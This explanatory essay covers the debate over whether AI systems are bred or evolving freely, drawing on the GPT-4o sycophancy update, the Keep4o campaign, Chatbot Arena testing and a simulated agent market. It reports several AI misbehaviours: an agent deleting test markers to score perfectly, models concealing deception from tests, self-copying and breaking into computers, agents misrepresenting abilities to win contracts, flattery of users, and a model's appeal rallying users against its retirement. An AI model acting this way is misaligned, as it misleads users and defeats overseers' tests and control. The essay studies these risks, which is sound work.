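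Boudry responded in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay that also appeared in Quillette in May. He condensed it into a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* the same month, and Boudry continued the argument in *What Does AI Want?*. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but Boudry objected in PNAS that the April paper had overstated how close it is.

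The April paper presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own programs, as a technique that brings AI closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replied that humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring, and that no agent reproduces outside the experiment.

He is right about the selection, so the system counts as breeding in that respect. But its agents write their own modifications, so humans have less control over the variation. The agent that earned a perfect score by deleting the markers shows that breeders can set the test and still not get the trait they wanted.

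### Breeding by many hands

The first objection in the April paper, as Boudry quotes it, is that he and Friederich assume central control. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter them cheaply. Users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread, so the process looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

Boudry answers that breeding has rarely had a central plan. Thousands of people, many with no long-term aim, produced medieval crops and dog breeds through separate decisions, as in Darwin's unconscious selection. He adds that dog breeders took their animals in many directions, and that different tastes among the breeders of AI systems likewise make it less likely that all the systems will converge on one type, such as a selfish one.

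The history of dog breeding supports Boudry's main point. Selection by many people is still selection by people, and it did not turn dogs back into wolves. His argument from variety is weaker. Dogs diverged in size, coat and shape, where owners wanted different things, but most breeds became tolerant of people, because most owners wanted that. Having many selectors therefore prevents convergence only on traits about which they disagree. If nearly everyone who adapts an AI model wants it to be obedient, the models will converge on obedience, which supports Boudry's case. If nearly everyone also wants it to be cheap, or to hold people's attention, the models will converge on whatever comes with those traits.

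Dogs also reproduce slowly. Pregnancy lasts about two months, and a puppy needs a mother, so governments can restrict a dangerous breed with some hope of success. England and Wales banned the breeding and sale of the American Bully XL at the end of 2023. An AI model file, by contrast, takes minutes to copy, and once strangers have it, its publisher can't get it back. One reckless AI developer among thousands therefore matters much more than one reckless dog breeder.

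Boudry's answer also relaxes a condition from his earlier work. *The Selfish Machine* says that AI stays domesticated only if decisions about which systems to copy or discard follow overarching principles of planning. Medieval farmers had no such principles, and neither do the programmers on Hugging Face. If planning is necessary, open-weight models already don't qualify as domesticated. Otherwise, "domesticated" means only that a person made each decision to copy, which is a weaker assurance than the word suggests.

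### Owners with other aims

A developer may breed a model for docility, but according to the April paper, a platform that uses the model may favour versions that keep people engaged or slip past content filters, and attackers may favour versions that are good at attacking. This later selection could bring back the "selfish" traits the developer removed.

Boudry accepts the facts but describes them as breeding rather than blind evolution. People select a system for addictiveness because they want it to be addictive, just as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible, and the harm comes from their wish for profit.

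That reply preserves the definition of domestication but makes it much less reassuring. Boudry and Friederich's example of dogs is reassuring because an owner has to live with the dog he chooses, and a bad choice may bite him. But when a platform selects for engagement, the harm falls on its users, and when an attacker selects a trait, the harm falls on a victim. Domestication tends to produce animals that suit whoever controls their breeding. Other people benefit only to the extent that their interests match the breeder's, or if the law makes the breeder pay for the damage.

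A developer's goal also does not bind later owners. OpenAI can train its models to be faithful to human intent and refuse customers who misuse its service. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot retrain other people's copies or cut off those who misuse them, and the next owner can train the docility out.

### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's main objection is that AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may erode their control over reproduction, whereas animal and plant breeders selected for traits, such as fur colour or milk, that left their control intact. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reproduces a diagram of this argument. *Evolving AI* (2026), a commentary on the paper, adds that people have never bred an animal more intelligent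 than themselves.

Breeders selected dogs, horses and cattle for tameness, which directly affects control. According to the institute's announcement, breeding has made domestic animals more controllable. The contrast is therefore too simple, but a better version of the objection still holds. Breeders could select for tameness without also making animals better at outwitting them, while AI developers can't easily separate the two.

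Boudry replies that greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring a wish to dominate or escape. Programmers have spent decades improving chess programs, which now far surpass every grandmaster and are as easy to control as ever. He thinks a desire for self-preservation or dominance would have to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The Price equation shows how much the chess example can prove. Let *x* be a system's ability and *y* how easily people can control it. Suppose fitness rises by *a* for every point of ability and by *b* for every point of controllability. The selection term for controllability is then

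*a* Cov(*x*, *y*) + *b* Var(*y*),

where Var(*y*) is the variance of *y*. The first part is the side effect of selecting for ability, and the second is the effect of people preferring systems they can control.

In an invented example, the covariance between ability and controllability is −0.5, so more capable systems tend to be harder to control, and the variance in controllability is 1. If the strength of selection is 0.4 for ability (*a*) and 0.1 for controllability (*b*), average controllability falls by 0.1 per generation. If people care more about control and *b* is 0.3, it rises by 0.1, even with the same selection for ability. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect the covariance to be large and negative, while Boudry expects it to be near zero and *b* to be well above zero.

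A chess program can only choose moves. All chess programs are equally easy to switch off, so *y* does not vary and both parts of the formula are zero. Decades of selection for playing strength therefore could not have changed controllability, however intelligence and control are related in other systems. The example refutes the claim that every kind of intelligence produces a desire for power. It is not evidence about agents that can write code, send messages and edit files, which can be hard to control. The marker-deleting agent could raise its score by changing the thing that measured it, which a chess program cannot do.

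Boudry's distinction between ability and desire is still important, and his critics tend to blur it. The institute's announcement says that selection for intelligence will increase both the "ability and probability" of AI systems deceiving people and escaping control. It is hard to deny that a more intelligent system would be better able to do these things, but whether it would be more likely to do them depends on its dispositions, and evidence about dogs or chess can't settle what those are.

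There is some evidence that people select for controllability as well. Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment, meaning closer agreement between what AI systems do and what people want from them. Newer models score better on alignment tests, and the pressure to release them has created strong incentives to build alignment tools. In terms of the formula, *b* is positive, and developers' corrections help through the transmission term. Müller and colleagues stress instead that usefulness and controllability trade off against each other, so companies lose performance when they increase control. Neither side measures the covariance, which would require scores for both traits from many systems, with alignment scores that reflect how the systems behave outside the tests.

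### What breeders can't see

That last requirement raises the remaining objection, that breeders can select only on what they observe. Müller and colleagues predict that as AI systems grow more complex, people will inevitably judge them by their outward behaviour, as a breeder judges an animal. They add that such testing can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

Tests before release can miss rare faults that later appear in use. Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation in a million. A test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 1 percent chance of revealing the fault. If the developer releases the model and it handles 100 million conversations, it will fail badly about 100 times.

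Boudry accepts that this risk is real but not new. For thousands of years, breeders successfully selected dogs by appearance and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. *The Selfish Machine* describes how breeders have sometimes accidentally produced poisonous potatoes when a dormant gene became active again. People survived such accidents partly because each affected only one variety, grown in particular fields. A fault in a popular AI model could do wider harm, because every copy has it and the copies run in many places at once.

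Deception is worse than a rare fault because a deceptive system's behavior depends on who is watching. The April paper argued that models already deceive in ways that stop people from telling which systems are safe. Boudry and Friederich had anticipated something like this and gave two replies. First, an AI system would hide selfish aims only if it already had some, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Second, the process would count as Darwinian only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last, without designers ever noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich knew of no good reason to expect that.

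Their first reply is correct, but selection can preserve a trait it did not create. Imagine a hundred candidate models, ten of which have acquired unwanted aims in training. Eight of the ten reveal those aims in tests, and two conceal them. Developers reject the eight, which cuts the share of bad models from 10 percent to about 2. That is a great improvement, but both remaining bad models are deceptive, and repeating the same tests will not remove them. Boudry and Friederich accept that deception could lead to catastrophe without a gradual build-up. They set such cases aside because natural selection would not be the cause, but admit that this would be a small consolation.

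Boudry (2026) questions whether language models deceive at all. Boudry argues that models learn from text by people, who lie, so they produce lies where lying fits the story. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) similarly attribute reported deception, threats and blackmail to what models have learned from records of human social life. In biology, Boudry argues, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, but a language model's future spread doesn't depend on whether its deceptions succeed. Companies also retrain models when they detect deceptive behaviour.

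Müller and colleagues reply that it hardly matters whether deception evolved or came from training. In their view, a system that can mislead people and act on its own has leverage over them either way, and could use it to gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with heritable variation.

Boudry's claim that nothing depends on a model's success at deceiving is too strong. If customers keep the invoice program that hides its mistakes, its spread depends on deceiving them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zonghao Ying and colleagues in which AI agents bid for contracts and could rewrite their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, and those that did so won more contracts. This falls short of Boudry's standard for a Darwinian explanation, in which honest agents would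 lose out to deceptive ones over many generations, because each agent changed itself and there were no competing lineages. But it shows that deception can give agents an advantage, which is one of the conditions he thinks are missing.

His point about retraining also has a weakness. Companies select against the deception they detect, so a model can pass by concealing its deception better, as happened when Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning. Tools that inspect a network's internal workings could give developers an advantage dog breeders never had, but only if the tools can find what doesn't show in the model's behaviour.

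### Facts, words and precautions

Part of this dispute is only about the word "selfish". The April paper asks who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sucrose and cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating ingredient. Boudry thinks this is like saying that poodles' genes manipulate people by making poodles fluffy, which explains nothing that the owners' taste for fluffy dogs doesn't already explain. Both sides could agree that a company chose a chatbot's addictive trait, that the trait spread, and that users suffered. An experiment could not settle any remaining disagreement about whether the chatbot is selfish.

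Boudry's wording usefully draws attention to the company, which a court can fine, but it fits some cases badly. *The Selfish Machine* itself says that talk of selfish ideas is extremely useful when people copy things without much thought, such as addictions, superstitions and catchy tunes. Much software selection is similar. People may set a program to compare two versions of an app and keep whichever one users spend longer on, without anyone examining or choosing the trait that makes it absorbing.

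The factual disagreement is about who now controls the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry describes AI as having been under "total domestication for all of its history". Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They concede that this behavior did not result from evolution, but argue that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

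The answer depends on what control means. Boudry is right about nearly all the AI systems in use if it means that a person decides to make each copy. But if it means that people could stop a line of models from reproducing, they lose control of a model once its weights have spread widely. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to PNAS, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say that regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing how far a deployed system, including the software around the model, can evolve. Such an assessment could count the running copies that no person decided to start and record whether those copies pass on changes.

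Without such figures, the two sides rely on different attitudes to risk. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, arguing that when experts consider the collapse of society possible, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that precaution also harms people. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine during the COVID-19 pandemic for fear of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Boudry allows that a stricter rule may make sense for dangers that are catastrophic and irreversible.

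Their immediate recommendations overlap more than the argument suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, but thinks it plausible that some will eventually get loose anyway. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AI helping to hunt feral AI. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry go much further. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want central human control over the reproduction of AI systems to remain "absolute and complete". Taken literally, that would end the free copying and altering of published models, including most of what programmers now do on Hugging Face.

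## Which traits do users and buyers select for?

Customers help shape a company's models even when the company has complete control over copying them, because it watches what customers like, use and pay for, and builds the next version with that in mind. Customers influence models by several routes, which differ in what competes and what counts as winning.

| Route | What competes | What counts as winning |
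|---|---|---|
| Ratings used in training | Answers to the same request | A thumbs-up |
| Side-by-side tests | Two versions of one model | Better ratings, more use |
| Leaderboards | Models from many companies, some unreleased | Votes from strangers |
| The menu inside an app | One company's newer and older models | Daily use |
| Subscriptions | Rival companies | Payment |

In the Price equation for released models, customers' choices between models belong to the selection term. Ratings used in training belong to the transmission term, because they change what a developer builds. A user can give a thumbs-up in a second, based on how one answer felt. A customer may cancel a subscription after months of experience, but the company can't tell from the cancellation which trait drove them away. Developers therefore learn much more about what pleases people immediately than about what serves them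 well over a year.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It remained the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, the longest run of any model after the original one, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in its first year. The last, in April 2025, made it strikingly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy.

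A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained what had gone wrong. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Engineers decide how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

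Adding user ratings to the reward signal can make a model flatter users even if nobody wants it to. As an invented example, suppose the main reward signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If users' ratings have a weight of *w* and the main signal has a weight of 1 − *w*, the honest answer earns 8 − 3*w* and the flattering one 6 + 3*w*. The flattering answer scores higher when *w* exceeds one third.

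OpenAI believed something similar had happened. It thought the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift. But the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so the account doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up button.

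The update then did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

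The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also began to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, and added tests for sycophancy.

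Within a few weeks, users' ratings and the trial favoured the flattering version, and the public reaction then helped to get it removed. The reaction came quickly because the flattery was obvious. A version only slightly more flattering than the last would probably have passed the same tests without complaints, and another small increase after that might have passed too.

### Do people prefer to be flattered?

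Researchers have since tested whether people favour flattering models. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first asked 11 leading models for personal advice. The models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer of each post had behaved badly, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

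Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some got a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and the others got one that disapproved. On a seven-point scale, people who got the endorsing chatbot rated its answers 0.46 points higher and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher, or about 13 percent. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

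This comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery. According to an earlier version of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Most people would rather return to an adviser who approves of them than to one who condemns them, and few commercial chatbots condemn users by default. The researchers had considered a neutral chatbot, but found that people often took neutral answers as approval.

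Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral option. They had 500 American adults briefly discuss a personal problem with three versions of the same model, one that agreed with them, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged them. The versions were shown in random order without descriptive labels. When asked which version they would most want to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the one that agreed, compared with the 33.3 percent expected by chance. If three such chatbots started with equal market shares and every customer chose as these people did, the share of the one that agreed would rise from 33.3 to 54.6 percent, a fitness of 1.64.

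People who chose the flattering version were more likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. So they may have wanted a chatbot that understood them, and agreement may have been an easy way to make them feel understood. A chatbot that showed it had understood someone and then disagreed might do better than the neutral and challenging versions did, but the experiment didn't include one.

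The result also casts doubt on one of OpenAI's remedies, letting users choose among several personalities. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice won't be enough, because many people will choose the flattering option.

Whether flattery keeps customers is a separate question. In a longer experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none, and asked those with a chatbot to have 12 conversations over three weeks. The flattering chatbot made people feel more understood, and this effect grew over time. By the end, its users were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups, but this is weak evidence against an effect on loyalty. The researchers paid participants and gave them a $10 bonus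 for finishing, whereas a customer who pays $20 a month has a financial reason to leave.

All these experiments had American participants and dealt with personal problems. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a spreadsheet for errors presumably wants it to find them.

### Could users keep a model alive?

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o and several other older models. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised by the lack of a notice period. Conversations that people had started with GPT-4o now opened in GPT-5.

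Many users protested the removal of GPT-4o under the slogan "Keep4o". Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts in the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 percent described relying on it for work, with some overlap. One person who ran a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow". Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported that other customers were cancelling their subscriptions.

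OpenAI gave way within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, let paying subscribers choose GPT-4o again and said usage would determine how long it stayed, according to Entrepreneur India's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5, Adds Custom Personalities, Brings Back GPT-4o After User Backlash*. He also planned to make GPT-5 warmer, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

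The reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, since only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates how many people preferred it. Only subscribers could choose GPT-4o, and they had to pick it from a menu, while the percentage seems to cover all users. ChatGPT had also begun moving some emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had selected. Even 0.1 percent of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025 would be 500,000 people.

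The protest was largest around the retirement. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, an average of almost ten per account. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent mentioned its style or the quality of its answers, and 28 percent mentioned the lack of an equivalent. These proportions are rough because Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts. The most active campaigners may also differ from other GPT-4o users.

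Users' attachment clearly helped to bring GPT-4o back. It is less clear that attachment helped to keep the model available afterwards, because models without a comparable campaign lasted as long or longer. OpenAI had also removed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in August, and it retired them from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 and o3, also removed in August, were still available in May 2026, when OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that it would retire them because of limited use. The campaigners may have helped to bring back the other old models too, but they don't seem to have kept GPT-4o available for longer than those models.

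Users' devotion to GPT-4o may even have counted against it. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it led to less unhealthy emotional reliance than GPT-4o. In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. A model that lasted this way while harming its users would be selfish in the evolutionary sense. GPT-4o is the closest well-documented case, but OpenAI still retired it.

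GPT-4o's traits survived better than the model did. OpenAI says that users' feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which got improved personalities, a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions before the retirement. They could only imitate GPT-4o, because OpenAI had never published the weights. If it had, anyone with suitable hardware could have kept running the model, and a few thousand determined people would have been plenty to keep it in use.

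### Winning votes before release

Another route from users to design runs through Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rate players of games. A model with score *A* should beat one with score *B* with probability

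1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)),

so a lead of 50 points means winning about 57 percent of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 2 million of these contests and found that the Arena let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The organisers didn't guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

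Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because some will score high by chance. The study's error margins are roughly 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95 percent margins, the top scorer among 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points too high. The gain is larger when the variants differ in quality. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from only 10 variants, which is hard to reconcile with the simulation.

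They also tried it on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069. The difference was within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Votes can shape training too. Singh and colleagues trained models on data mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. As that share rose from zero to 70 percent, the models' win rate on a test built from Arena-style requests rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but their performance on other tasks improved little. Pleasing Arena voters is therefore partly a separate skill, and a developer that uses Arena scores to choose which model to release is selecting for that skill as well as general ability.

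Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which sells competing models and has submitted some to the Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study because they believed the site showed Cohere's models too rarely. The private testing matters less if buyers ignore the rankings. Singh and colleagues describe the leaderboard as highly influential in the press and the industry, but they didn't measure its effect on sales.

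### Pressure in the other direction

Flattering, popular models can also cost a company money. In late August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. A week later, the company announced the system that later angered the Keep4o campaigners by moving some sensitive conversations to a different model. The timing suggests the lawsuit had some influence, though OpenAI was already working on emotional reliance. If so, one family's legal claim affected how ChatGPT handled such conversations more than thousands of subscribers' preferences did.

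Character.AI, which offers chatbots as companions and fictional characters, has faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits may well have contributed, but the company also faced bad publicity and questions from regulators, so it is unclear from the timing which pressure mattered most. The ban also changed who could use the chatbots more than how the chatbots behaved.

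Businesses that buy AI to serve their customers have a more direct reason than individual users to care about accuracy, because they may have to pay for mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its website's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, but an airline that answers millions of questions could face many such claims. A person who enjoys a flattering chatbot's bad advice may never connect it with later harm, such as the end of a friendship.

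Many business customers also want a model that stays the same. They build software around a particular version through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs use its models, and an unannounced change can break that software. OpenAI therefore sells dated versions with fixed behaviour. When it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept the model available through the API, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms. Software developers' need for stability thus kept part of the GPT-4o family in service after users' affection was no longer enough to do so. This didn't help the campaigners much, because the newest dated version was from November 2024, and four days after the retirement OpenAI withdrew the later version that had matched the one in ChatGPT.

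*AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) makes the broadest claim about helpful pressure, that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment. Its main evidence comes from Petri, an AI agent that holds realistic conversations with a model to try to provoke deception, sycophancy, sabotage and other faults. A second model then scores the conversations for these faults. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said that Petri gave his team the first alignment measure it could improve against step by step. Scores for misaligned behaviour fell substantially during 2025, while models became more capable.

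Boudry calls this "domestication working as advertised". The improvement is evidence against the idea that commercial pressure must make models worse, but weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement. Rinehart doesn't compare companies that face more competition with those that face less, and staff concerns, bad publicity or laws aimed at developers could have had the same effect. He also says that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is "a different story altogether", although it competes in the same market as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He warns that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable.

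A second difficulty is that once developers train and choose models to improve a test score, the score may rise faster than the behaviour it is meant to measure, as it can on Chatbot Arena. Petri has an advantage over popular votes because it tests for faults that users may enjoy or fail to notice. But companies still need to check its results against what their models do in ordinary use.

### Different markets, different traits

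The best-documented pressure is for agreeableness in chatbots that give personal advice. Experiments show that people favour it, and the April update shows how that preference can get into a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The evidence for warmth comes from customers, who complained until OpenAI put more of it into later models. A chatbot can be warm without flattering users, although a company that trains for warmth using ratings may get flattery too. On public leaderboards, models demonstrably gain by appealing to voters who see one exchange and don't have to deal with the consequences of the answer.

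The best evidence that businesses select for a trait is for stable behaviour, which OpenAI sells as a feature. Accuracy very likely matters to them too, because errors harm them, but this is an inference from their incentives. To confirm it, researchers would have to track whether customers leave models that make more mistakes, controlling for price and ability. Tracking consumers in the same way could show whether flattery keeps them subscribed. Simulated markets can test parts of these questions faster, though with invented customers.

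None of these cases involves buyers rewarding a model for hiding its mistakes or resisting replacement, the traits that would most support Hendrycks's fears. But they show that a trait can spread from a market that rewards it to one that doesn't. Companies often sell the same model, or close variants of it, to lonely people and to accountants. If ratings from lonely users make the model more agreeable, it may also become less likely to tell an accountant that the figures are wrong.

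## Can competition produce traits that nobody rewarded?

If an AI model has become too agreeable to tell an accountant that the figures are wrong, that is a correlated trait. Accountants never asked for it, but it spread because it came with something other customers liked.

The Price equation implies that a trait buyers ignore will still shift if it varies together with one they care about, as controllability might with ability. This happens even if nobody measures the ignored trait or knows that it exists. For example, suppose customers choose chatbots purely for speed, and chatbots tend to give two more rude answers per thousand for every second they save. If that tendency holds, selection that makes the average chatbot three seconds faster will also add six rude answers per thousand.

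### Foxes bred for tameness

The best-known experiment on correlated traits began in Siberia in 1959. The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev wondered why many domestic animals have floppy ears, curly tails and mottled coats, even though people had bred them for purposes as different as transport and food. He suspected that people had always needed animals that wouldn't attack them, and that the genes behind tameness also affected the other traits.

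He and his colleague Lyudmila Trut tested this on silver foxes, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) reports that the team scored hundreds of foxes in every generation on tameness alone and bred from the tamest tenth. Within six generations, some foxes licked the experimenters' hands and whined when people left. Within a decade, some had floppy ears and curly tails. By the fifteenth generation, their stress hormones had fallen to about half the level in wild foxes.

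Dugatkin describes one possible explanation. Early in development, cells from a region of the embryo called the neural crest migrate to many parts of the body, where they help form glands, pigment and cartilage. If breeding for tameness reduces the number of migrating cells, it could calm the animal and also change its coat and ears.

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) argues that Belyaev's experiment doesn't show that selecting for tameness produces other traits. His foxes descended from animals that farmers on Prince Edward Island, in Canada, had been breeding since the 1880s, and most of the supposed effects of his selection had already appeared on the Canadian farms. A 1922 photograph shows Leo Frank, who later supplied 65 pairs to Russia, holding a fox in his arms.

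The effects were also less common than in the popular story. Curly tails occurred in 9 percent of the selected foxes and 1 percent of unselected ones, and pale patches in 12 percent and 1 percent. Ears were slow to stand up in 0.23 percent of selected foxes and 0.17 percent of unselected ones. Lord and colleagues add that in such small populations, chance alone can make a trait much more common. If the same genes caused both tameness and the other traits, the tamest foxes should have been the most likely to have curly tails or pale patches, but they found no data on whether this was so.

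Other researchers defended Belyaev. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder replied that finding the traits in the founding foxes can't disprove a link with tameness, according to *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, which proposes a third explanation. The hypothesis remains possible because the Canadian foxes were also unusually friendly, but the experiment still doesn't prove it. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* notes that the experimenters periodically brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding and random change.

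Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the domestication syndrome*, think that domestic animals share a small core of traits, but see little evidence that single genes with several effects produce it. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, dispute that even this core exists. For example, some of the evidence that domestication shrinks brains compares domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which turned out to descend from domestic horses.

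Newer evidence comes from red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens. In *Selection for tameness alters play-like behaviour in red junglefowl*, Oscarsson, Gjøen and Jensen (2025) bred one line for low fear of humans and another for high fear over 14 generations. The tamer birds grew faster and had smaller brains, as domestic chickens do. Their chicks also played more overall, and more with objects. But they ran and flapped about more than the fearful chicks, whereas domestic chicks do this less than wild ones. Because only one line was bred in each direction, some of these differences could be due to chance, but the results make it more plausible that breeding for tameness changes other traits.

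Correlated traits probably exist in animals, though the most famous example, in foxes, is weak evidence for them. A convincing case needs an unselected group for comparison and measurements showing that the two traits occur together in individuals. Researchers can get both much more easily with software than with foxes.

### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues ran their simulated market with 20 AI agents at a time. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

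Every agent began with 1,000 units of an invented currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote.

An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and asked Claude to rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The new agent inherited only the rewritten prompt.

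Nobody told the agents the rules about payments or bankruptcy, and they received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the rules either, so the agents could not decide to cut corners and the rewriting could not aim at profit.

At the start, neither market was survivable for long. The average agent lost 215 units a round where errors brought fines and 209 where tokens cost money, so its balance would run out in the fifth round. The populations then went in opposite directions. These are averages over ten runs of each condition:

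| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Charging for tokens destroyed accuracy, although no rule in that market penalized a correct answer. The model multiplies large numbers much more reliably when it writes out its working. Because the researchers had switched off its separate reasoning mode, an agent that wrote little could do little working. Surviving prompts in this market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the market with fines contained instructions to double-check calculations.

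Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. The correlation was nearly the same within each condition, including the one without selection. The link therefore came from the model, and the market only determined whether the population moved toward higher or lower values of both.

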